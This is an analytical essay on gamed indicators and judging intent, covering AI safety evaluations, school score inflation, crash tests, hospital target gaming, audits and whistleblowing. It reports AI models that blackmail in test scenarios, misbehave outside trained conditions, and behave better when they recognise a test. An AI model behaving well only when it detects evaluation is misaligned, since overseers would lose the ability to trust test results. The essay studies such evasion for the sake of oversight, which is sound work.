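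The researchers compared many datasets on the same test, so luck probably made the best one look slightly better than it was, though hardly enough to explain a fall from 22% to 1%. The audits are Anthropic's own and cover a limited set of faults. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues say that even this score does not guarantee safety in every situation.

Results from the released models suggest the same conclusion, although the models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

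Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. But they consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to break its rules). A test can cover the whole of such a fault, so a fix that works on the test is complete. They regarded blackmail, however, as a symptom of a much broader problem. A developer therefore has to judge how far a fault extends before it can tell whether its remedy is narrow, and it can get this wrong in good faith.

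### Reallocation, coaching and cheating in schools

Teachers whose pupils face an important exam have a similar choice between preparing them for its questions and teaching the subject more broadly. In *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*, Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, compares a test to a poll of 2,000 people before Colombia's 2010 presidential election. Those people's votes mattered only as evidence of how everyone else would vote. Likewise, a pupil's answers to 40 maths questions matter mainly as evidence of how well the pupil knows the rest of maths.

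Score inflation is a rise in scores that is larger than the rise in what pupils have learned. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015), Koretz separates three responses to testing that can cause it:

- *Reallocation*: teachers spend more time on the parts of a subject that the test emphasises, and less on other parts that also matter.
- *Coaching*: teachers prepare pupils for incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions or the details of its marking scheme.
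- *Cheating*: someone breaks the rules, for instance by changing answers.

Teachers may also respond by working harder, giving more lessons or finding better methods, and these usually produce real learning.

Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways. Koretz treats a test as a collection of elements, each with a "test weight", which is how much it affects the score, and an "inference weight", which is how much it matters for the conclusion people want to draw. If *pᵢ* is performance on element *i*, *tᵢ* its test weight and *wᵢ* its inference weight, then

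score = Σ *tᵢpᵢ*, and goal = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

In the ten-situation example, the test weight is ½ for each tested situation and 0 for each untested one, while the inference weight is 1/10 for all ten. Reallocation raises performance where *tᵢ* is large and neglects it elsewhere. Each measured *pᵢ* can be accurate, since the error comes from adding them up with the wrong weights.

Coaching can distort the measurement of a single element. One test-preparation book told pupils that the sides of right-angled triangles are often in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises these ratios can answer some questions about Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it. Models can have a similar weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that a model can refuse particular wordings of a harmful request without robustly avoiding the harm, as shown by published attacks that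 reword or translate requests.

Cheating normally requires an intention to mislead, but a teacher can shift lesson time to the tested material in the sincere belief that it matters most. Coaching is harder to classify. Koretz cites a review sheet with a question about how much each member of a band must raise, given by 12,000/*b*. The question on the real exam was about how much each cheerleader must pay, given by 420/*n*. Koretz labels this "coaching (cheating?)". It was cheating if whoever wrote the sheet had seen the exam, and shrewd preparation if they had guessed the question from past papers, but the pupils' scores would be equally inflated either way.

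Choosing questions that match the curriculum does not prevent score inflation. Koretz explains in Education Week (2008) that scores become inflated even when everything on a test is important, if teachers neglect other important material to make room for it. Developer B resembles these teachers, but developer C does not, because it neglected nothing.

#### The evidence for score inflation

Researchers usually look for inflation by comparing scores on a test that schools are under pressure to do well on with scores on another test of the same subject. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and punishing schools based on a state test. The legislature required this test to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test on which schools were under much less pressure, so scores on the two should have changed similarly. Between 1992 and 1994,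 fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations on the state test and fell by 0.03 on NAEP. In mathematics, gains after three years were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. The reading gain therefore looks like inflation with no general improvement, while perhaps a quarter of the mathematics gain carried over to NAEP.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reported the first study of this kind. A large, poor urban district had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year when the district switched tests, then recovered as schools got used to the new one. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again in 36 schools. After they adjusted for the different ages of the tests' national norms, the typical school scored six months lower on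 the old test than on the new one. Reading results were less consistent, and one comparison found almost no difference.

Lower effort on a test that did not count is unlikely to explain a gap of six months. The researchers gave about 135 pupils a second version of the district's current test, also without consequences, and the scores were within about a month of the official ones. Practice on the first version could, however, have hidden some loss of effort.

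Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, rejects this line of research and blames inflated scores on lax security. In the 1980s, a doctor named John Cannell found that every US state using certain national tests claimed to be above the national average. Phelps points out that these tests carried no rewards or penalties, but schools often ran them themselves and reused the same questions for years. University entrance exams such as the SAT have serious consequences, but they also have tight security and changing questions, and Phelps says they show no score inflation. Phelps also argues that prolonged drilling lowers scores, that tests without consequences are unreliable because pupils lose interest, and that nobody can replicate the 1991 study because its authors will not name the district.

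The complaint about the unnamed district is fair, and the study deserves less weight because of it. The objection about effort is weaker against the Kentucky results. Pupils who never tried hard on NAEP would have scored low in both years, but a real gain should still have appeared unless they tried even less the second time. Koretz accepts that the district in the 1991 study faced no formal penalties, but argues that teachers only have to feel pressure to raise scores.

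The two accounts also have more in common than Phelps suggests. Koretz thinks inflation depends on predictable questions, and the security that Phelps recommends includes changing the questions. Phelps acknowledges that teachers who never meant to cheat became familiar with reused questions and could easily prepare pupils for them. So on either account, scores can be inflated without anyone trying to deceive. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter of the field's standard handbook, Ho and Polikoff (2025) side mainly with Koretz. They say the research convincingly shows that evidence gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify using the test to hold schools accountable.

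### Cars that protected the driver better than the passenger

Researchers who study schools struggle to separate learning from familiarity with a test. Crash tests are easier to interpret because engineers can run the same test on the other side of the car.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars, introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. The test is demanding because the impact bypasses the car's main front structure. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

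IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three others would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, found that this kind of intrusion was the main reason for the different ratings.

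In two of the cars, including the RAV4, engineers could see the difference between the sides once they removed the bumper covers. Two others looked symmetrical but performed much worse on the passenger side, possibly because the manufacturer had used thicker or different metal on the driver's side.

The same RAV4 did well on both sides in an older test that hits 40% of the car's width. IIHS was not surprised, because authorities in countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side, and many cars are designed for sale worldwide. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it always hit the same side, so in both kinds of crash the car's protection roughly matched the sides that were tested.

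None of this shows that carmakers meant to deceive anyone. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, because many cars carry only a driver. Yet the untested side also mattered, since more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. A buyer who assumed that a good rating covered both front seats would have been mistaken.

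The improvement for drivers was real. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The effect in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because the data covered frontal crashes of every kind. A reinforced door frame works as well on the road as in the test, unlike the emissions controls in Volkswagen's diesel cars.

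### When general capability raises a safety score

The crash ratings measured protection, even if only for one seat. In AI, a model's score on a safety test can also rise because the model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined how often this happened with the tests then in use.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend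 to look less safe.

| Safety test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes about social groups | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Bias when a question lacks enough information | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the answer a user seems to want | −66.8% |

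The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test. A developer could have raised its score on either by training a larger model, without any safety work. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

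Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as misrepresenting gains in capability as advances in safety. They say that people can exploit confusion about what counts as safety "intentionally or not". One of their examples is a version of the BBQ bias test in which each question contains enough information to answer it. The test's designers included these questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind reported these scores as a safety measure, which Ren and colleagues describe as a mistake.

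A safety score that correlates highly with capability is not necessarily misleading. More capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, and a customer would be right to value this. But it is a mistake to credit the gain to safety work, or to assume that it extends to deliberate misuse, where capability can increase the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

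Later research found that a safety test's correlation with capability can depend on how the test is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records.

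R-Judge's official score has a more basic flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how many of its warnings are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.690 without reading any of the records. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A developer that trained its model to label more records unsafe might honestly report a better score even if the model's judgement had not improved.

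On a test of whether models resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. AgentHarm, another of the four tests, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and does not count refusals separately. The model with the best score, Llama-3.1-8B, was also among the least knowledgeable, so some of its apparent safety may have come from being unable to do the tasks. The researchers ran each model only once per test and treat their analyses as exploratory, so the exact correlations are less reliable than the finding that the tests rank the same models differently.

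A single test may measure several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Several separate dimensions predicted a model's answers to new questions far better than a single number did, which suggests that refusal is not one general trait. A model could therefore raise its HarmBench score by improving along one of these dimensions without becoming better at refusing harmful requests in general.

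### Models that recognise a test

In the examples so far, the untested situations have differed from the tested ones in some obvious way, such as the side of a car or the wording of a request. A model might also behave differently just because it recognizes that it is probably in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and never mistakes real work for a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

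0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by more than half, to 1.95%, only because the model is better at spotting tests. Both versions misbehave 20% of the time in real use.

Developers discuss this problem in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's tests and risks. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often said that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so. The company therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real versions of these scenarios. Unlike Developer A, which withheld results because they were bad, Anthropic gave a reason for thinking its results were poor evidence.

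Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown similar awareness. These are the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, which could plausibly have made the scenarios easier to recognise. That training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic has continued to report awareness since it adopted other methods. It assessed Claude Opus 4.5 for evaluation awareness in November 2025. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it reported significant rates of awareness and of reasoning about being graded, neither of which the model always put into words.

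The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why such results are hard to interpret. Anthropic found that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, but also that it mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Sonnet 5 may well be both better behaved and better at recognising tests. By the arithmetic above, greater awareness could account for part of the measured improvement, so the size of the real gain is uncertain.

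Some of that uncertainty now affects Anthropic's judgements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes sections on awareness of graders and on the reliability of the alignment assessment. It also raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. The stated reason is greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not evaluation awareness as such.

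When a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, we can ask whether its developers intended this and whether the model did. At Volkswagen, engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so any intent was theirs. An AI developer may have written no such software, because training can come to favour caution on test-like prompts without anyone intending it, as in the example of the 40 training methods.

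A model may behave better in a test than elsewhere for several reasons. It may have learned to respond differently to prompts with certain features, without having any aim. It may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Or it may behave well in order to pass, but would act differently if it thought nobody was checking. We can ask which of these is happening without deciding whether a model has intentions in the full human sense. If the model remarks in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, that is evidence that it recognised the test, but it does not establish that the model would otherwise have behaved worse.

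A failure can be strategic on the model's part but not the developer's, or the reverse. A developer acting in good faith could release a model that behaves well strategically during tests, and the published score would then mislead customers without anyone at the company intending it. If its staff discovered that a new training method had mainly made the model better at recognising tests, and still advertised the score as evidence of safety, the failure would become strategic on the developer's part, whether or not the model had any aim of its own.

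## Telling the cases apart from outside

Suppose a customer will buy only models that falsely report finished work in fewer than 10% of test runs. Developers A, B and C all report 5%, so all three qualify, and so would a developer whose model had become honest in every kind of work. Bevan and Hood argue that an overseer who knows only that an organisation has met its target cannot tell which of four things has happened:

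- All is well, and performance is what the overseer would want everywhere, whether or not anyone measures it.
- Measured performance is good, but at the expense of unacceptably poor performance where nobody measures.
- Measured performance looks fine, but what the organisation does is at odds with the purpose of the target.
- The organisation missed the target and concealed this by manipulating the data.

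A missed the target and hid this by choosing which runs to publish. B scored well, but other safety work suffered as a result. C is harder to classify. Its model meets the target but misses the point if customers also wanted honesty in long unsupervised jobs. Yet C did nothing that conflicted with that purpose, and no unmeasured work suffered. Bevan and Hood were writing about organisations that change their behaviour to meet a target, so their list has no obvious place for an honest improvement that doesn't extend beyond the conditions tested.

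The argument assumes that the overseer does not know how many organisations are honest. Knowing this would be of limited help, because even a customer who was certain that a developer was honest could rule out A's conduct but not B's or C's.

### Evidence about the score and evidence about intent

To learn more, an outsider needs evidence that the indicator no longer tracks the goal, which further testing can provide, and separate evidence about what people at the company knew and wanted. The table shows the results to expect from three checks on the three developers.

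| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the published test many times | About 20% false reports | About 5% | About 5% |
| Compare file deletion with last year | Unchanged | Unchanged or worse | Unchanged |
| Compare false reports in long unsupervised jobs with last year | Unchanged | Unchanged or better | Unchanged |

A's deception is the easiest of the three problems to expose if an outsider can run the test under the same conditions. If A replies that it used different settings, the discrepancy may look like a dispute about methods. B and C pass the repeated test and would probably also pass a version with new office tasks, because their models really did change. A gain that disappears on new questions, by contrast, came mostly from familiarity with the old ones. Testing may not distinguish B from C at all. If B's neglect has not yet made file deletion worse, both models may have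 improved on the test and stayed the same everywhere else.

An independent measure can also cast doubt on a whole rating system. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between English hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their intensive care for adults. Results bunched just inside a threshold are another warning. If the limit were 5% and most developers reported 4.9%, some might be picking favourable runs, but others might have stopped work once they passed.

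None of these checks identifies a state of mind. A bug in A's scoring software could produce the same discrepancy as its deception.

Internal documents are usually better evidence of intent, because people often write them before they have to defend themselves. Volkswagen's engineers discussed their software's purpose by email years before regulators asked about it. But outsiders seldom see such documents without a leak or a court case. Witnesses can explain why people acted as they did, but they may want to protect themselves or hurt a former employer.

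Timing is easier to observe. A developer that adds a safety check the day before a test and removes it the day after was probably aiming at the test. Less extreme timing is ambiguous, since honest developers also change their work when a new test appears.

What a company withholds, and whether it says so, also matters. Company A did not mention its bad runs, whereas Anthropic said it had withheld some of Claude Haiku 4.5's results.

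How an organization responds to contrary evidence can be just as informative. Volkswagen's employees misled regulators, while Anthropic's researchers published the limits of training on test-like scenarios. Publishing bad news is evidence of good faith, but not proof, because a company may expect others to find the problem anyway. Of the nine English hospital trusts that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, four identified the adjustments themselves. The other five were discovered only after outsiders applied pressure.

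### Four emergency departments in New Zealand

Research on New Zealand's emergency departments is a good model because it combined both kinds of evidence. From 2009 the government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Tenbensel and colleagues used records from 2007 to 2012 to compare lengths of stay at four hospitals before and after the target, and looked for three statistical signs of gaming.

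The first is *terminal-digit preference*, an excess of times that end in a particular digit. If staff record times accurately, about a tenth of stays between 360 and 369 minutes should end in a 0. The longest stay that meets the target is 360 minutes, so a surplus of zeros suggests that staff entered late patients as on time. At Hospital 2 the share of zeros peaked at 24% in 2011. The other nine digits averaged about 8% each, so roughly 16 of every 24 stays recorded as 360 minutes look suspicious.

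Innocent rounding could also produce a surplus, but that surplus should have been visible before the target. At three of the hospitals it appeared only after 2009, and Hospital 2, the exception, had set its own six-hour target in 2008. Checking for a surplus will still miss a false entry of 355 minutes.

The second sign is a spike just before six hours among patients whom the hospital admitted to a ward. The researchers divided stays into 15-minute intervals and calculated the height of the spike as

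*a* − (*b* + *c*)/2

where *a* is the percentage of these patients who stayed 346–360 minutes, *b* the percentage in the interval before and *c* the percentage in the interval after. If the three figures are 9%, 4% and 2%, the height is 6 percentage points. In 2009 only Hospital 2 had a spike, and a small one. By 2012 three hospitals had spikes of around 4 points, and Hospital 1 had one of more than 8.

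A spike is weaker evidence than a surplus of zeros. Staff can produce a spike by entering false times or by moving patients to a short-stay unit to stop the clock, but also by getting patients to a proper ward sooner. In England, a similar spike at four hours accompanied a real fall in deaths.

The third sign is a large share of stays of 15 minutes or less, which the researchers found only at Hospital 4. In 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had such short stays, mainly because the hospital counted family doctors' referrals who went straight to the short-stay unit. Each one counted as a success. Tenbensel and colleagues say this made the target significantly easier to meet, but the direct effect on the official figure may have been small. Hospital 4 reported 97.8% for the last three months of 2012. If 24% of patients in those months also had very short stays, the figure without them would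 be

(97.8 − 24) / (100 − 24) = 97.1%

which is still above the target. This calculation leaves out how much slower the department might have been if it had cared for those patients itself. Even so, a clear sign of gaming need not mean that the indicator was far wrong.

#### When gaming grew, and who was behind it

The signs of gaming grew stronger over time. Patients benefited from the target, probably because they moved through the hospitals more smoothly, but the improvements came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. Hospitals also gamed more as they got closer to the target. At Hospitals 3 and 4, gaming increased after they opened new facilities in 2011, which gave staff somewhere to move patients who were about to exceed six hours. An evaluator who correctly found real progress in the 2010 data could therefore still have been wrong to trust the 2012 figures.

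The researchers could not tell from the records who had decided to game the target, or why, so they used 68 interviews that one of them had conducted with 55 clinicians and managers in 2011 and 2012. The interviewer had not asked about gaming, but the team later searched the transcripts for words such as "fudging". Staff at all four hospitals had described "clock-stopping", or recording that patients had left the department while they were still there. One person at Hospital 2 called the practice unsafe and attributed it to the charge nurses, who the person said came out with the managers when a patient had been there for nearly six hours.

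By 2011–12, gaming was most extensive at Hospitals 1 and 4, which had little else in common. Hospital 1 was small, started fairly close to the target and spent about $6 per emergency visit on meeting it. Its new chief executive put direct pressure on emergency staff, who had few free beds and often moved patients into ward corridors or falsified records. Hospital 4 was large, started far below the target and spent about $32 per visit. Its senior managers made the target a priority for the whole hospital, and their strategy included the short-stay unit and the way referrals were counted. Interview evidence linked the gaming to senior management at both hospitals, though the motives and methods differed.

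At Hospital 3, managers applied less pressure, and some clinicians objected to removing patients from the system early. Hospital 3 was the only one of the four to miss the target, with 84.8% at the end of 2012. A minister who judged the hospitals by their official figures would have ranked Hospital 3 last, even though it had the most resistance to gaming.

People who mention fudging unprompted in an interview have little reason to invent it, but their remarks do not show how often it happened, and others may have kept quiet. The researchers also worked out their explanation after seeing the pattern in the data, and four hospitals are too few to test it. Still, the records and the interviews both support the main claim that staff stopped the clock early.

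Statistical signs can also stop working once people know about them. Staff who learn that investigators count zeros can enter 357 minutes instead. Bevan and Hood note that statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to historical data, would have identified Harold Shipman, the doctor who murdered his patients, in 1988, but that he would probably have kept his killings below the threshold if he had known it. The same monitoring would also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion.

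### Surveys, testers, auditors and whistleblowers

An AI developer's published safety score is often a single percentage, so outsiders have no distribution to check for spikes. They have to rely more on asking the company, testing its models, inspecting its records and listening to its staff.

A survey is most useful when a company admits something unflattering. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations and had not mentioned them in the model card's summary. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. Neither admission suggests that the company meant to mislead, and volunteering such facts is some evidence that it did not.

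Flattering answers are weaker evidence, but they commit a company to a statement that someone may later disprove. One company told the institute that its agreements with staff contain no clauses that could deter them from disclosing AI risks. If a contract with such a clause came to light, it would show that the answer was false, and whoever gave the answer might have to explain what they knew. If asked a similar question about the number of test runs, developer A would have to confess or lie. The question would not expose C, which does not know about its own problem.

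Outside testers can discover things a developer doesn't know, especially if they use tasks the developer has never seen. Google DeepMind says it does not log what outside testers enter or what the model answers, which should make it harder to train on their questions. But the developer often controls what the public learns. Testers must get OpenAI's approval before publishing pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own high-level summaries. This control need not distort the results. OpenAI points out that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had not changed its conclusions or tone after the company's review. But people who read only a company's summary cannot know whether it left out a bad result, and testers who find a bad result may still not know why the company missed it.

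Auditors could learn more about the reasons. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting independent experts interview staff and see non-public information such as training processes, governance records and how computing power is allocated. At A, a complete log of test runs would reveal the runs the company withheld. At B, the records might show that work on file deletion had lapsed, and interviews could establish whether anyone had noticed the danger. At C, the records would contain nothing suspicious, so the auditors would themselves have to think of testing long unsupervised jobs.

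Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Auditors at a lower level may still catch a company that deceives them, for example if they find a revealing email. But if they find no evidence of deception, the company may have hidden it.

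Whistleblowers may know what a company is hiding without needing permission to look. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from staff on almost every visit. They suggest that a visit to the Bristol heart surgery unit might have uncovered its problems in a way that statistics alone could not, because staff there were distressed by what was happening.

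Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, or fail to prove their case. The Future of Life Institute describes a Google employee in Britain who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. Google later dismissed the manager for gross misconduct, but a judge rejected all three of the employee's claims. An absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. The institute found no public reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about what this meant. Staff may have had no complaints, or been afraid to make them.

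### Meta's whistleblowing policy

A company can encourage staff to speak up by promising to protect them, and outsiders can grade that promise. For the July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute used public documents and survey answers to rate 29 features of each company's whistleblowing rules from 0 to 10. Meta averaged 4.7, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 1.0 for xAI. Meta earned full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids and for protecting people who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators.

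Meta scored 0 on whether it makes clear that non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise a company, cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. The institute gave a 0 wherever it found no information, and Meta's main whistleblower policy is not public, so the score does not establish that Meta's rules allow such agreements to silence people.

Meta's conduct is a better guide. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir highly critical of its executives. Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement, and it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Index's reviewers cited this and other cases of suppressing dissent, and gave the company a D+ for governance and accountability.

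The dispute has continued since the institute finished collecting evidence. Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* reports that Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court, arguing that it had violated her right to free speech. Meta responds that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, describes her as still under the order in December. Her lawyers also allege that Meta monitors her speech and associations.

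In a separate case about social media addiction, Meta asked a judge to bar a whistleblower from testifying as a penalty for the alleged loss of evidence. The judge refused, calling the request an attempt "to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

This is good evidence that the written rules make Meta look more welcoming to critics than it is. An engineer who has read about the fines may hesitate to report a danger despite the policy. But the evidence doesn't show why Meta wrote the policy, since several motives could have led to the same text. Managers may have wanted to impress outsiders. Compliance staff may have written it in good faith, with no say over what the company's lawyers do. Or Meta may sincerely want to hear about dangerous AI through internal channels, and see no conflict with enforcing a contract against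 the author of a book about Facebook in the 2010s.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how little a written policy can say about motive. Imagine that an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere about wanting staff to report dangers or to want only the appearance of it. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish a reasonable policy, seeing one raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to just 53%. Now suppose that 10% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would enforce a non-disparagement agreement against a prominent critic, regardless of what their policies say. Learning that the company has done so lowers the probability to

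(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 22%

The conduct changes the estimate much more than the policy does, because almost any company can easily publish a policy. An outsider with these beliefs should still give the company about a one in five chance of being sincere. To find out whether it is, the outsider would need to know what the people who wrote the policy expected it to achieve, perhaps from early drafts, emails or their own testimony.

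## What intent changes about blame

Reading every email at an AI developer would not settle who deserves blame for a misleading safety score, or how much. Intent to mislead is the clearest ground for blame, but it isn't the only one. We blame drivers who hit someone while looking at their phones, even though they meant no harm. Criminal law grades the states of mind between malice and innocence, and those grades are useful here even when nobody has committed a crime.

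### Degrees of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for the criminal laws of US states, distinguishes four degrees of fault. They apply separately to each part of an offence, so one first has to specify which part is being judged. In the table, the degrees apply to the fact that a published score makes a model look safer than it is.

| Degree | What it requires | A manager who publishes the score |
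|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the result | Wants customers to think the model is safer than it is |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Only wants to meet a deadline, but knows that customers will draw the wrong conclusion |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the score is misleading and publishes it without checking |
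| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Has never wondered about it, though a careful manager would have |

Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small lapse is not enough. Negligence does not make someone guilty of a crime unless a particular law says it does. Everyday blame does not require a gross deviation, and people often criticise ordinary carelessness.

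Wilful ignorance means suspecting an unwelcome fact and taking care not to confirm it. A manager at developer B might tell staff not to test whether the new model deletes files, so that no bad result goes on record. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. The exception would protect a manager who has come to treat the score as safety itself and sincerely sees no danger, though that manager could still be negligent. A manager who thinks there is a modest chance of trouble and looks away is reckless, a level of fault between knowledge and negligence.

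Developer A acted with purpose because it withheld its bad runs to make customers believe the 5% figure. An engineer at A who disliked the plan but prepared the misleading chart acted with knowledge.

B's staff did not realise that their score concealed a danger, so at most they were negligent. But they had once worked on file deletion and let the work lapse, so they cannot easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. If customers had already lost files to last year's model, the lapse would be hard to defend. If the problem had never caused trouble, moving staff to work on false reports may have been a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

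Developer C is the hardest to blame, but how much blame it deserves depends on what others in the field know. Anthropic has published its finding that safety training on ordinary chats did not fully carry over when Claude acted as an agent. A developer that read this and then sold a model for long unsupervised jobs without checking the model's reports on those jobs would have less excuse than one working a few years earlier.

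### The argument that structural failure excuses

People who defend good-faith developers often rely on an argument like this:

1. A developer deserves blame for a misleading indicator only if it intended to mislead.
2. A team working in good faith does not intend to mislead.
3. So a team working in good faith does not deserve blame for a misleading indicator.

The argument is valid, and it explains why it would be unfair to treat C like A, but the claim that blame requires an intent to mislead is too strong. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong drug without reading the label deserves blame, even with no wish to harm the customer. So does a developer that publishes a score before anyone has looked at a transcript to check whether the scoring software works.

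A defender can answer that blame requires a choice, and careless people do not choose to do wrong. One response is that an earlier choice may have produced the ignorance. A manager who cut the testing budget knowing that this would leave risks undetected is to blame for the ignorance that followed. But sometimes there is no such choice. The manager who disbanded B's file-deletion team may honestly have thought that the problem was solved. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame in such cases, while others hold that caring too little about a risk is a fault even if the person never chose to care so little. The second view fits ordinary practice better. Someone who forgets to collect a child from school did not decide to abandon the child, but few parents would accept that as a full excuse.

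The statement about good-faith teams is true by definition, but a team can lose its good faith without changing anything it does. Suppose an outside tester emails B that its new model deleted files without permission in 30 of 200 trials, compared with 10 of 200 for the old one. B's engineers may honestly suspect a flaw in the tester's setup, and they are not obliged to believe a single email. But if they think the tester may well be right, check nothing and go on advertising the 5% figure as evidence of safety, they are reckless. If they then confirm the result privately and keep the advertisement, the failure has become strategic, even if nobody at B planned to deceive customers.

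### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

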